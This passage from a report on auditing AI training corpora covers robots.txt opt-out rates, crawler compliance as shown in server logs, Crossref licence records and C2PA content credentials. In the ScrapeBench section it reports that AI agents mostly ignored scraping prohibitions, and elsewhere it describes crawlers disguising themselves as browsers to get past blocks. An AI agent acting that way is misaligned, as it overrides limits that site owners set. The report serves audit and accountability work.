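Large sites opt out much more often than ordinary ones. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari et al., 2024) found that the gap was already wide in April 2024 among the domains behind C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three public training corpora. Of the roughly 2,000 domains that supplied the most text to each corpus, 26.5% had a robots.txt that barred at least one AI developer or web archive from the entire site, compared with 3.4% of a random sample of domains. All three corpora come from Common Crawl, so the 3.4% figure probably has the same downward bias as the Slovak list.

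The share also depends on whether sites or tokens are counted, because large sites contribute more text. Domains with restrictions supplied 5.0% to 6.6% of the tokens in the three corpora, up from about 1% in mid-2023. Longpre and colleagues also estimated that terms of service restricted 43% to 53% of the tokens, but in the five-country study fewer than 0.1% of sites had terms that refused text mining or AI training. The earlier estimate counted tokens rather than sites, and it included terms that ban crawling in general, which many sites had adopted before generative AI.

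More recent studies also find that popular sites opt out more often. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found in 2025 that 10.6% of the million most visited sites blocked GPTBot, compared with 25.2% of the top thousand. In the five countries, sites on a global popularity list opted out 3.6 to 13 times as often as other sites. Opt-out rates can also fall when sites remove their rules. Liu and colleagues counted 484 popular sites that dropped their rules against GPTBot between August 2023 and October 2024, many of them owned by publishers that had signed licensing deals with OpenAI.

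News publishers opt out most. The IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, runs a monthly survey called Metawatch. According to IPTC's *About Metawatch*, the survey covers a curated list of 554 major publishers worldwide, and the run of 1 November 2026 crawled 477 of them. The opt-out figures in IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals* use a larger denominator because they also count publishers whose robots.txt blocked Metawatch's crawler. Excluding these publishers would repeat the error in the Common Crawl lists. The method note gives the denominator as 504, but the published breakdown adds up to 509, and the percentages match 509.

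Of these 509 publishers, 250 (49.1%) block at least one of 63 tracked crawlers, and 123 block more than 20. The most frequently blocked are CCBot (by 41.3% of the 509), ByteDance's Bytespider (38.5%) and GPTBot (38.1%). The list includes a few crawlers whose main purpose is not AI, such as the Internet Archive's, so the 49.1% may be slightly too high. Only nine publishers have a TDMRep file, and eight of those also block a crawler, so including TDMRep files would add one publisher to the count.

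### Which news sites remain open

Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2026), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, compared reputable news sites with misinformation sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. Among sites with a robots.txt, 60.0% of the 3,179 reputable ones blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the 493 misinformation sites. The gap had widened since September 2023, when the rates were 23% and 4.6%. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report that 55.4% of outlets rated high for factual reporting block GPTBot, compared with 3.7% of those rated low. Both studies used the same ratings, so any errors in them would affect both results.

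Popularity might explain part of the difference. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues argue that it does not explain all of it, but they compared popularity ranks only among sites that block crawlers, which included just 45 misinformation sites. They have more direct evidence from the 10,000 most popular domains, where ten of the 14 misinformation sites they could check placed no limits on AI crawlers.

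Robots.txt also makes misinformation sites look more open than they are. When the researchers requested home pages under the name ClaudeBot, Anthropic's crawler, 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites blocked the request. Under an older Anthropic name, the figures were 18.0% and 10.2%. These blocks leave no record that an auditor could check later.

If developers respect robots.txt, their corpora will tend to lose reputable news faster than misinformation. In FineWeb, a large English dataset made from Common Crawl, the share of text from outlets with high factual reporting fell from 0.46% in the first 2020 release to 0.26% in 2025. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti do not claim that opt-outs caused this drop, and other changes in what Common Crawl collects could also explain it.

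### Coverage figures for an audit

These rates are shares of sites, whereas coverage is the share of relevant items that carry an opt-out. If the relevant items are the pages of owners who object to training, the auditor also needs to know what share of owners object. If half of Slovak owners objected and every opt-out came from one of them, coverage would be 4.30% divided by 50%, or 8.6%. Defaults lower this figure because some opt-outs belong to owners who don't object. Nearly all artists seem to object, so coverage among them is close to the 8% of their sites that carry a refusal.

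Few other groups of owners have been surveyed, so an auditor will usually have to start from the share of sites:

| Population | Share that opts out | Signal counted | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reachable sites in one country (Slovakia) | 4.30% | Any opt-out from AI training | October 2026 | Lawenda |
| Sites recorded by Common Crawl in five countries | 0.70% to 3.82% | Any opt-out from AI training | October 2026 | Lawenda |
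| The million most visited sites | 10.6% | Full block on GPTBot | August to September 2025 | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti |
| The thousand most visited sites | 25.2% | Full block on GPTBot | August to September 2025 | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti |
| Major news publishers worldwide | 49.1% | Block on at least one of 63 crawlers | 2026 | IPTC |
| Reputable news sites with a robots.txt | 60.0% | Full block on at least one AI crawler | 2025 | Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues |
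| Misinformation sites with a robots.txt | 9.1% | Full block on at least one AI crawler | 2025 | Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues |

The date of the crawl can matter as much as the population. In a corpus with pages from 10,000 Czech sites, drawn at random from Common Crawl's records, an auditor should expect about 382 sites with an opt-out if the crawl was in October 2026. About 300 of those would carry Shoptet's default. If the crawl was in July, before the release, the auditor should expect only about 84 sites with an opt-out.

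## Whether crawlers obey, and what server logs can prove

Robots.txt cannot stop a crawler. In the EU, a refusal in the file can have legal force, but *Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025), a paper on contract law, describes compliance as voluntary and notes that ignoring the file is not clearly illegal. An auditor who finds a refusal therefore still has to check whether crawlers obeyed it. The main evidence is the website's server log, which has a line for every request the server receives.

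### Matching a request to a rule

An invented and slightly shortened line looks like this:

```
203.0.113.7 [12/Nov/2026:09:14:22 +0000] "GET /reports/budget.html" 200 18204 "GPTBot/1.3"
```

A server log entry records the visitor's network address, the time, the page requested, a status code, the number of bytes sent and the claimed user agent. Status 200 means the server sent the page, while 403 means it refused, so the visitor received no copy.

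Even if the owner had banned GPTBot from the whole site at 08:00 that morning, this request might not be a violation, because a crawler may rely on its copy of robots.txt for up to 24 hours. The auditor has to look further back in the log for GPTBot's last request for that file. If GPTBot fetched it at 20:00 the evening before, its copy still allowed the page at 09:14. A request at 21:00 on 12 November, with no new request for robots.txt in between, would be a violation if the visitor really was GPTBot.

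The log shows that the server sent robots.txt but not what the file contained, so the auditor also needs dated copies of the file. The log may also miss some requests, because a delivery network such as Cloudflare can answer them from its own stored copies without contacting the owner's server. For *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, a study of how AI search services retrieve web pages, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) turned this storage off on one test site so that every request would reach their log. On an ordinary site, the auditor would need the delivery network's logs as well.

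### How often crawlers comply

The simplest measure of compliance is the share of a crawler's requests that robots.txt allowed. This can mislead, because a crawler that never requests closed pages scores 100% even if it never reads the file. A better test is to change the file and see whether the crawler's behaviour changes. An earlier log study, which Chen and colleagues cite, served three versions of robots.txt and found that compliance fell as the rules became stricter, so a crawler that follows a mild rule may still ignore a ban. Bots that collect data for search engine optimisation complied most, search engine crawlers were among the least compliant, and AI crawlers fell in between.

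Most of the well-known AI crawlers in a test by Liu and colleagues obeyed robots.txt. Nine visited the researchers' sites uninvited over six months, and seven of them, including GPTBot, ClaudeBot and CCBot, complied. ByteDance's Bytespider fetched the file and ignored it, and ChatGPT-User, which OpenAI uses to fetch pages for its users, came once without requesting the file. Less prominent operators did much worse. Of 23 third-party crawlers the researchers also tested, 20 never fetched robots.txt.

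Most figures from working websites come from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. TollBit, which sells content licensing, reported that in the first half of 2026, about 15% of identified AI page fetchers on European sites reached addresses that robots.txt had closed to them. *TollBit finds 15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached URLs* (Fernandez, 2026) reports that some fetchers did so on about half of the sites that named them in robots.txt, and others on fewer than 15%. The trade publication PPC Land warns that a newer agent may have a low count only because few sites name it in their files, which leaves it few rules to break.

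### Pages fetched for a user

Many of these disputes depend on whether robots.txt applies when a user's question triggers the request. RFC 9309 sets rules for crawlers and does not mention such requests. OpenAI's documentation says robots.txt may not apply to ChatGPT-User, and the AI search company Perplexity says the same about Perplexity-User. Anthropic says all three of its bots follow robots.txt, including Claude-User, which fetches pages for users.

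Chen and colleagues checked these statements between September and November 2026. They put a different tag in the page address for each service, so they could attribute a request regardless of the name the visitor gave. Claude-User had requested robots.txt within the hour before 99.9% of its page requests, and ChatGPT-User never requested it. The researchers conclude that OpenAI does not honour the file, but their test sites allowed every crawler, so ChatGPT-User did not violate any restriction. Liu and colleagues had earlier seen ChatGPT's assistant fetch and obey robots.txt. OpenAI's practice has apparently changed, so an auditor needs evidence from the period being audited.

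The user agent does not always show why a company requested a page. Liu and colleagues found that Meta used the names FacebookExternalHit and Meta-ExternalAgent both for collecting training data and for answering users. A site owner who finds Meta-ExternalAgent in the log cannot tell from the name which purpose the request served.

Server logs are also a poor measure of how often a service used a page. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, all reused a copy fetched for one customer to answer another customer's question, which left no new entry in the log. Conversely, OpenAI's software downloaded Markdown and XML files and then rejected them as unsupported, and xAI's used only the first half megabyte of longer pages. In both cases the log would show a complete download.

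### False names in both directions

xAI's software did not identify itself in Chen and colleagues' tests. It claimed to be Safari or Chrome on a Mac, sent a median of six requests per question, and spread them over more than a thousand networks. The researchers checked 100 of these requests by hand and found that only 38 came from hosting providers. In an ordinary log, the rest would look much like visits from human readers. The researchers recognised them only by the tags they had planted in the addresses.

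In August 2025, Cloudflare reported that Perplexity was using a similar disguise, with undeclared user agents and changing networks, to fetch pages from sites that had banned its declared crawler. Chowdhury (2026), in *terms.txt*, recounts the dispute and leaves open who was right. Cloudflare sells protection against bots, so it has a commercial interest in such findings, but it also sees traffic to many sites and can notice patterns that a single site owner would miss.

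Even if Cloudflare was right about every request, its report would not show that Perplexity trained a model on the pages. According to Apify's list of crawlers, Perplexity's documentation describes PerplexityBot as a search crawler that respects robots.txt and does not collect data for training foundation models. Perplexity-User generally ignores the file because a user has asked for the page. The auditor would have to establish that the disguised requests were Perplexity's, whether they came from a crawler or from users' questions, and then what Perplexity did with the pages.

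Some scrapers identify themselves as a well-known crawler, perhaps because many sites admit it. In the log study that used three versions of robots.txt, some apparent violations by otherwise obedient bots came from such impostors. A log entry that names GPTBot is therefore weak evidence against OpenAI until the auditor has checked the IP address.

That check works best for companies with their own networks, because an impostor can easily copy Googlebot's name but cannot easily send requests from Google's network. It works less well for OpenAI and Anthropic. In Chen and colleagues' tests, both companies' page fetchers sent requests from one or two cloud networks, where other customers can also rent servers. For these fetchers, the auditor needs a list of the exact addresses the company used at the time.

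### Signed requests

Web Bot Auth is meant to replace guesswork about a crawler's identity with cryptographic signatures. The crawler's operator publishes a public key at a fixed address on its own website and keeps the matching private key secret. The crawler signs each request with the private key and includes the address of the operator's site. The web server fetches the public key from that site and uses it to check the signature. An impostor can copy the crawler's name but can't produce a valid signature without the private key.

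Web Bot Auth is not yet a finished standard. According to Chowdhury, an IETF working group adopted it as a working document on 1 September 2026. A companion draft would let operators publish a description of each crawler and its purpose. If a server stored the signatures with its log, an auditor could later show that a request came from someone who held the operator's key, which is much better evidence than the name a crawler gives.

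A crawler's signature identifies its operator but not what the operator does with the page. Chowdhury proposes that crawlers also sign a statement of purpose, such as search or training, and points out that the signature would prove who made the statement but not that it was true. The signed statement would still help an auditor, because it would be evidence against an operator that declared "search" and then trained on the page.

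Signatures protect honest crawler operators from impostors much better than they expose dishonest operators. A crawler that poses as Safari would send no signature, as ordinary browsers do, and a site that refused every unsigned request would also shut out its human readers.

### Tracing a visit to a chatbot

In *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) found a way to identify crawlers even when they give a false user agent. They set up 20 websites about invented people and companies. Each page had ten gaps for details such as a home town or an employer, and the server filled them differently for each visitor. It treated requests with the same user agent and network as coming from one visitor. For example, the server might give Googlebot one birthplace for a painter and give a different one to a visitor that claimed to be a Chrome browser. If a chatbot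 later named the second birthplace, it had received the information through the supposed browser.

After two months, in March and April 2026, the researchers asked 22 chatbots about the invented people and companies, and 18 returned facts that could be matched to a visitor. A match required at least two facts served to the same visitor, because a single fact could match by chance. The sites had 592 distinct visitors each on average, and the smallest pool of possible values had 4,761 entries, so a value chosen at random from that pool would match some visitor's about one time in eight. If a chatbot invented all ten facts at random from pools of that size, two or more would match the same visitor only about once in 850 attempts.

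The table gives some of the matches.

| Chatbot | Visitors whose facts it repeated | Publicly documented |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OAI-SearchBot, OpenAI's search crawler | Yes |
| Claude | The crawler of the search engine Brave | Yes |
| Gemini | Googlebot | Yes |
| Perplexity | PerplexityBot and Googlebot | Only PerplexityBot |
| Grok | Googlebot and visitors posing as Chrome and Safari | No |
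| Kimi, from Moonshot AI | Googlebot and visitors under eight browser or app names | No |
| Solar, from Upstage | Visitors posing as Chrome, Safari, Firefox and Edge | No |

Six of the 18 chatbots repeated facts shown only to supposed browsers. About half repeated facts shown to a search engine their developer does not own. All the Googlebot visits behind these matches came from Google's own network, so Seiden and colleagues infer that chatbots such as Perplexity and Grok took the facts from Google's search results.

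Different questions probably explain why the result for Claude differs from that of Chen and colleagues, who saw Claude-User fetch pages directly. Chen and colleagues gave the chatbot a page's address, while Seiden and colleagues gave only a name and a short description, so Claude had to search for the page first.

The researchers then took ten of the sites offline and used robots.txt to ban all crawlers from the other ten. Over the next two weeks, 12 of the 18 chatbots kept returning facts from both groups of sites. This does not show that anyone broke the ban, because crawlers had copied the pages before the ban and search engines still had them in their indexes. The experiment didn't include sites that had banned crawlers from the start, so it didn't test how well an early ban works.

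These matches are evidence of live retrieval rather than training, because the researchers told the chatbots to search the internet and the sites had been online for only two months. DuckDuckGo's Duck.ai stopped returning the facts when the researchers closed the sites and resumed after the sites reopened. A model that had learned the facts in training would not lose and regain them within weeks.

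To detect training on a page, an auditor would have to switch off the chatbot's search function and question a model trained after the crawl. Seiden and colleagues suggest extending their method to training over a longer period. Even then, a model might fail to repeat a detail it had seen only once, so a missing detail would be weak evidence that the page was not in the training data.

### Data from an archive or a supplier

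Even if a site's server log contains no requests from OpenAI, OpenAI's training corpus may still include the site's pages, because OpenAI could have taken them from Common Crawl or bought them from a company that ran its own crawler.

Content can also reach AI services indirectly, through search indexes. If a site's owner blocks all of Anthropic's crawlers but admits Brave's, the site's content may still appear in Claude's answers. PPC Land reports a similar pattern in a BuzzStream study of 4 million citations in answers from ChatGPT and three Google services. Blocking AI crawlers had much less to do with whether the services cited a site than most publishers assume.

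AI agents now make it easy for almost anyone to become a supplier. *ScrapeBench* (2026) asked six agents to collect data from 1,626 websites that explicitly prohibit scraping. Given a neutral request, five of them almost never complied with the prohibition, and the sixth, Grok, complied on 11% of the sites. Compliance rose above 70% for GPT, Claude and Gemini when the request included the text of the site's terms and its robots.txt. Such an agent's visits show at most which tool collected the pages, not who ordered the collection or where the data went next.

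A log can still help to trace an indirect route if the auditor has access to the corpus. Suppose a newspaper publishes an article at 18:00 on 2 May and corrects a figure in it at 10:00 the next morning. If the corpus contains the uncorrected figure, someone copied the article during those 16 hours or from a copy made then. The log may show that CCBot was the only declared crawler to fetch the page in that time. The auditor can look up the article in Common Crawl's archive and compare it with the text in the corpus. If they match, including any errors, the archive is a likely source, although a disguised crawler could have taken the same version. The newspaper could remove that doubt for future articles by varying a harmless detail for each visitor, as Seiden and colleagues did.

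## Publishers' licence records and text-mining links

Scholarly articles have a licence record outside the publisher's own website. Most journal publishers register their articles with Crossref, a membership organisation that runs a public database of research publications. Each article gets a DOI (digital object identifier), a permanent code that still leads to the article after its web address changes. Publishers supply the records and are responsible for keeping them correct, as Crossref's *On metadata enrichment* explains. The database held 180,034,490 records on 14 March 2026, about two thirds of them for journal articles. If an auditor can identify an article in the corpus, its record may show the licence even when the text itself does not.

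### What a record contains

A Crossref guide for text miners looks up a real article, DOI 10.1155/2014/413629, and finds links to a licence and to the full text. The sample record in Crossref's *License information* has more detail. It appears here in simplified form, with a last line that adds a typical full-text link:

```
DOI      10.5555/pubdate1
Licence  version: vor   start: 2011-01-11   address of the terms
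Licence  version: am    start: 2012-01-11   address of the terms
Licence  version: tdm   start: 2012-01-11   address of the terms
Link     version: vor   type: PDF           intended application: text-mining
```

"vor" stands for the version of record, the article as published. The accepted manuscript ("am") is the author's text after peer review but before the publisher's layout, and "tdm" is a version intended for text and data mining. Each licence entry gives the web address of the terms, the version they cover and the day they take effect. On 1 June 2011, only the first licence in this record was in force, so no listed licence covered a copy of the accepted manuscript made that day.

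The link in the last line gives software the address of the text but grants no permission to use it. Crossref designed these links for both open-access and subscription publishers, so a link may lead to a file that only subscribers can open. A researcher has to follow the separate licence address to find out whether text mining is allowed. Links can also be intended for other uses, such as similarity checking, which publishers use to detect plagiarism.

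Crossref warns in its guide that the lack of a licence in a record doesn't make the article free to use. The publisher may not have sent one. Even when a record includes a licence address, the linked page may not be machine-readable. Crossref complains that many members link to their general terms and conditions, leaving readers to work out which terms apply to which version and when. Under the Hamburg ruling in Kneschke's case, such a link might therefore not be a valid opt-out.

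### The click-through licence

Crossref launched its text-mining service on 29 May 2014 with eleven charter participants, including Elsevier, Springer, Wiley and PLOS, according to infoDOCKET's *Crossref formally launches text and data mining services* (2014). Publishers that wanted researchers to accept extra terms could use a click-through licence. A researcher logged in, accepted or rejected each publisher's terms, and received a token to send with full-text requests. Crossref logged each decision against the token, which would have given auditors a record of which terms each researcher had accepted.

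Crossref's *Evolving our support for text and data mining* reports that only two publishers had continued with its click-through licence tool since the pilot and that Crossref had issued fewer than 300 tokens. Publishers had built their own systems, more articles had open licences, and new copyright exceptions in the UK and the EU had reduced the number of requests. Crossref retired the tool in December 2020 but kept the text-mining links and licence addresses in its records.

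### How many records have a link or a licence

In July 2017, 25,799,562 (28.9%) of Crossref's 89,377,410 records had a licence and 25,527,916 (28.6%) had a full-text link, according to its *Beyond OpenURL* (2017). In *Open reproducible publication research*, Spinellis (2023) later found text-mining links for 96,294,821 of 134,048,223 works (71.8%), though the data for 2022 were incomplete. The increase may be smaller than it looks, because the later count could include links intended for similarity checking.

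The announcement of Crossref's 2026 data file reports growth in abstracts and author identifiers but gives no totals for links or licences. Anyone can get current totals from Crossref's free query interface. *TDM click-through service*, Isaac's reply on Crossref's forum, gives a query that returns every work with both a full-text link and a licence for the text-mining version.

Coverage varies widely by publisher. The website Research Nexus Score, which uses Crossref's own statistics, gave these figures in March 2026 for works from the latest two calendar years:

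| Publisher | Recent works | With a licence | With a full-text link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsevier | 3,085,927 | 82% | 83% |
| Wiley | 934,900 | 75% | 20% |

An auditor who treated text-mining links as a sign of licensing would miss most of Wiley's licences. The percentages, from Research Nexus Score's *Elsevier BV* and *Wiley*, cover all types of record, including book chapters and journal issues, which can lower a publisher's figure. The Scholarly Kitchen (2026) reports that peer reviews and correction notices had lowered the score of the journal eLife, although 99% of its articles had abstracts. An audit of journal articles should use figures for articles alone. The Centre for Science and Technology Studies' *Crossref metadata statistics* (2025) breaks licence coverage down by publisher, publication type and year, using Crossref data from January 2025.

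Some openly licensed articles have no open licence recorded in Crossref. Jahn (2024), in *How open are hybrid journals included in transformative agreements?*, studied subscription journals that make some of their articles open. For 2018 to 2022, Crossref listed 742,369 of their articles under a Creative Commons licence, while the research catalogue OpenAlex classed 950,260 as open. Some publishers, including AIP Publishing, Emerald and the Royal Society, had presumably not sent their licences to Crossref. OpenAlex also had errors, and Crossref was more complete for Wiley. For articles from 2022, the two sources nearly agreed, with 249,511 in Crossref and 255,344 in OpenAlex. The lack of an open licence in Crossref is therefore weaker evidence of restriction for an article from 2018 than for one from 2022.

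### Sorting a corpus by licence

Crossref's guide describes a procedure for researchers that an auditor can adapt:

1. Find the DOI of each article in the corpus, or match its title and authors to a record.
2. Look up the licence for the version in the corpus, on the date of the copy.
3. Compare the licence address with a list of known licences, and class the article as open, restricted or unknown.

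The third step takes some manual work because somebody has to read the terms behind each licence address once, and Crossref's records contained 352 different addresses in 2017. One licence can also have several addresses. Crossref's materials link to version 3.0 of the Creative Commons Attribution licence (CC BY) by two addresses, so a program that accepted only one of them would class some open articles as unknown.

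*Lit2Vec* (Amiri, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar check on 1,074,638 chemistry papers from the Semantic Scholar Open Research Corpus, a collection of open-access full texts. It looked up each paper's DOI in Crossref, OpenAlex and Unpaywall, a service that locates free copies of articles. At least one of the three had a licence for 89.9% of the papers, and all three had one for 49.5%. *Lit2Vec* kept a paper only if two services agreed on an acceptable licence and the third did not contradict them. This left 582,683 papers, 54% of the original set, although some of the others had dropped out earlier because software could not process their text.

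The result is encouraging for auditors, but the collection is a favourable case because it stores identifiers with its texts and its papers are open access. Even so, about 108,000 papers had no licence recorded in any of the three services. Requiring two services to agree is also less strict than it seems because, as Jahn notes, OpenAlex reuses Unpaywall's evidence. For 12.2% of the papers that Amiri and colleagues kept, the two services that agreed were OpenAlex and Unpaywall, so a single error in Unpaywall could have produced both entries.

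A developer assembling a corpus can discard every paper whose licence is in doubt, as Amiri and colleagues did, but an auditor has to keep "restricted" and "unknown" separate, because only an article known to be restricted is evidence that the corpus contains restricted material.

The line between open and restricted also depends on the intended use. Three projects that selected articles by licence drew it in different places:

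| Licence | *The Common Pile* | *Lit2Vec* | *Evidence Inference* model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC BY | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| CC BY-SA (adaptations must carry the same licence) | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected |
| CC BY-NC (no commercial use) | Rejected | Accepted | Rejected |
| CC BY-ND (no adaptations) | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |

The first column gives the rule that *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a collection of openly licensed text, applied to articles from PubMed Central, a US archive of biomedical papers. The last column comes from *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026), which describes a model that extracts findings from medical trials. By its rule, 1,431 of 2,657 training articles (54%) were permissively licensed. The developer released a model fine-tuned only on those articles, but did not release a second model fine-tuned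 on all 2,657 because it was unclear whether such a model could have an open licence. An auditor should therefore report the number of articles under each licence, so readers can apply their own rule.

An article's presence in the restricted group does not prove infringement, because the developer may have had a contract with the publisher or relied on the EU's text-mining exception.

### Articles that the lookup misses or confuses

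Many web corpora contain articles without their DOIs, because text extraction has removed the page header or the line where the DOI appeared. Searching the remaining text for DOIs is unreliable, since most of the DOIs in an article belong to the works it cites. By Spinellis's counts, Crossref records that include a reference list have 33 references on average. A program that collected every DOI would therefore report many articles that the corpus does not contain. It should ignore reference lists and check each remaining DOI against the title of the text.

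If there is no DOI, the auditor can match titles or abstracts, but small differences in characters can make an exact comparison fail. Czuma (2026), in *Invisible to humans, visible to machines*, compared abstracts of 4,000 open-access papers from 2024 across four databases. PubMed, an index of biomedical literature, had replaced nearly all curly quotation marks and typographic dashes with plain ones, and OpenAlex had lost all special spaces. Crossref preserved the characters well but had abstracts for only 75.4% of the papers, and for none of the 360 from Elsevier. An auditor should convert punctuation and spaces to a common form before comparing texts, and should take Elsevier's abstracts from a database other than Crossref.

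A DOI can also be valid but absent from Crossref, because nine agencies register DOIs and their systems are not connected. According to *Beyond openness* (2025), many Chinese journal articles in OpenAlex have no DOI, probably in part because China's agencies offer no open metadata service comparable to Crossref's. The study needed more flexible matching to link these articles to a Chinese database. A corpus with many Chinese papers will therefore have a large unknown group, whatever the papers' licences are.

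Preprints, which researchers post before peer review, cause errors even when the match is correct. A preprint usually has its own DOI and licence, and the published article may have different ones. Crossref can record that one is a preprint of the other, but the licence doesn't carry over. Authors choose the licence on the preprint server arXiv, and only about 15% of papers there have one of the open licences accepted by the dataset described in *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025). If a journal later publishes one of the other papers under CC BY, a title match could lead the auditor to class its restricted preprint as open. Auditors also need to treat abstracts separately, because arXiv releases them into the public domain under CC0 whatever the paper's licence.

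The auditor can tell the versions apart by looking for journal page numbers, a publisher's copyright line or corrections made in proof. If text extraction has removed all of these, the auditor should classify the version as "unknown". The source of the copy also matters, because a pirate library's copy of an article can match a valid licence record.

### Licences that change over time

Many publishers keep an article under their own terms for an embargo period and then open it. Crossref's guide gives the example of a record with a proprietary licence from 3 February 2013 and a CC BY licence from 3 February 2014. If a developer copied the article in June 2013, the proprietary licence applied, although a lookup today would show both. An auditor can tell which licence applied from the start dates, if the publisher has supplied them. If the record links only to general terms, the auditor has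 to calculate the end of the embargo by hand.

Publishers can also change the record. According to Crossref, they have updated more than 80% of the records created between 2013 and 2020 at least once. That figure covers changes of every kind, and many would have left the licence unchanged, but some updates do change permissions. Crossref's *Helping researchers identify content they can text mine* reports that publishers marked over 23,000 articles as free for text mining within three weeks early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Crossref told them to update the records again if they later withdrew the free access. A current record could therefore show a restriction that did not apply when a copy was made in April 2020.

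Dated copies of the database help with this. Crossref releases a free file of all its records once a year. The latest contains nearly 180 million records in 208 gigabytes and runs into March 2026, according to *2026 public data file now available* (2026). Subscribers to a paid service also receive monthly copies, according to Crossref's *Metadata Retrieval*.

Suppose a developer copied an article in October 2025, and the auditor looks it up in the 2025 and 2026 files. If both show the same non-commercial licence with the same start date, that licence was very probably on record in October. If instead the 2025 file shows the publisher's own terms and the 2026 file shows a CC BY licence starting in January 2025, the publisher has changed the record and backdated the new licence. The monthly copies can show whether the change came before or after October. If it came after, the auditor should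 report that the developer copied the article while the record still showed the publisher's terms, and that the publisher later declared the article open from an earlier date.

A dated file records a licence's web address but not its text. Creative Commons licences are standard texts with version numbers, so the address is usually enough to identify the terms. But a publisher can change its own terms without changing the address, for example by adding a ban on AI training, and the record would stay the same. For articles under publishers' own terms, the auditor also needs an archived version of the terms page from around the time the article was copied.

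## Content credentials and permissions embedded in files

A Crossref record is stored in a database, and an auditor has to match it to the article. An image, video or audio file can contain its own record, which stays with every exact copy of the file. Content credentials are embedded records protected by a digital signature. Photographers and picture agencies also use older metadata fields for credits, captions and permissions. These fields have no signature, so anyone with suitable software can change them.

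Content credentials and embedded permissions matter mainly for models trained on media. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) note in the Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication* that C2PA metadata works for text only in structured formats such as PDF and Office documents. An ordinary news article on the web therefore has no content credentials, though its photographs may have them.

### How software makes and checks a manifest

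C2PA stands for Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Its specification calls each signed record a manifest. When a photographer exports a picture from an editing program that supports the standard, the program takes these steps:

1. It writes assertions, which are statements about the file, for example that a camera captured the picture and that someone cropped it.
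2. It computes a hash of the file's bytes and stores it as another assertion. If anyone later changes a byte that the hash covers, the hash no longer matches. The hash skips some parts of the file, such as the space for the manifest itself.
3. It lists all the assertions in a claim.
4. It signs the claim with a private key and adds a certificate, in which a certificate authority names the owner of the key. It can also obtain a time stamp from an outside authority.
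5. It stores the assertions, claim and signature in the file as the manifest.

A program called a validator checks the manifest in the order set out in C2PA's *Content Credentials*. It checks the signature, the time stamp, whether the authority has revoked the certificate, and the assertions. If the picture contains earlier versions or parts of other pictures, the validator checks their manifests too. Finally, it compares the hash with the file.

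A correct signature shows only that someone with the matching private key signed the claim. To connect the key to a name, the validator needs a certificate authority it can rely on. C2PA publishes a trust list of certificate authorities that meet its certificate policy and a separate list of time-stamp authorities (C2PA, 2025). If the certificate authority is not on the trust list, the signature may still be genuine, but the auditor has less reason to believe the name on the certificate.

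### A signed permission and an unsigned one

One assertion records whether others may train on the file. It has the label `cawg.training-mining`, after the Creator Assertions Working Group, which maintains it. The example in the Creator Assertions Working Group's *Training and Data Mining Assertion* (2024), a draft of version 1.1, looks like this in simplified form:

```
cawg.ai_training              allowed
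cawg.ai_generative_training   notAllowed
cawg.data_mining              constrained, with a note on the conditions
```

Under this assertion, a developer may use the picture to train an object detector but not an image generator. The assertion omits a fourth entry, which covers feeding the picture to a trained model. "Constrained" means that a developer should look up the conditions or ask for permission. If the assertion gives no conditions, "constrained" counts as "notAllowed" under the draft.

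Earlier versions of the C2PA specification included the same assertion, but its labels began with `c2pa.` instead of `cawg.`. In March 2024, Adobe's Leonard Rosenthol explained that a group concerned with identity, authorship and ownership had taken over the assertion, with no technical changes. An auditor should search for both prefixes, because older files keep the old labels.

The unsigned alternative is the Data Mining field in an image's ordinary metadata. The PLUS Coalition, which sets standards for image licensing, published it in September 2023, and IPTC adopted it a month later. In a draft, IPTC (2023) proposed values that allow data mining, allow it except for AI training, allow it except for generative AI training, or prohibit it outright.

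The opt-out clause in the EU copyright directive does not mention signatures, so an unsigned field might satisfy it as well as a signed assertion would. Without a signature, though, the auditor lacks proof of who filled in the field and when. An agency's own archive copy could supply that proof.

The field also lets photographers state a preference without relying on a newspaper's robots.txt. IPTC points out that the preference travels with the picture when an agency supplies it. This works only if the photographer can set the field and the newspaper keeps it. In July 2024, the chairman of FREELENS complained to Adobe on behalf of more than 2,000 German photographers that neither Photoshop nor Lightroom let them fill in the field (FREELENS, 2024, *Add Metadata option for IPTC Field "Data Mining"*).

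It is also unsettled whether developers that signed the EU's Code of Practice have to read the field. The European Commission's AI Office held a workshop on opt-out formats on 2 June 2026. Afterwards CEPIC, which represents picture agencies, asked the office to recognise IPTC metadata as an effective opt-out. The Commission's list of agreed formats was apparently still open then.

### Identifying where an image came from

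Even if a manifest contains no permission, an auditor can still use it to find out where an image came from. For example, the auditor can check a developer's promise to keep AI-generated images out of its corpus, or look for one company's output in another company's training data. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* suggests that a company that objects to its output being used this way can record its refusal in a manifest for the model.

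The digital source type entry for an image made by a generative model is `trainedAlgorithmicMedia`. OpenAI and Google put this entry in a manifest, but Meta puts it in an unsigned IPTC field, so an auditor who searched only for manifests would miss Meta's images.

Even tools that read manifests can miss some of them. IPTC summarises a March 2026 test by the publication *Indicator*, which posted AI-generated content on social media platforms. LinkedIn recognised all the content from OpenAI and Google but none from Meta. Pinterest recognised OpenAI's manifests but not Google's, which follow a different version of the specification. Many generators add no such label. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which only 18% of AI image generators used C2PA-style labels and 38% had adequate watermarking.

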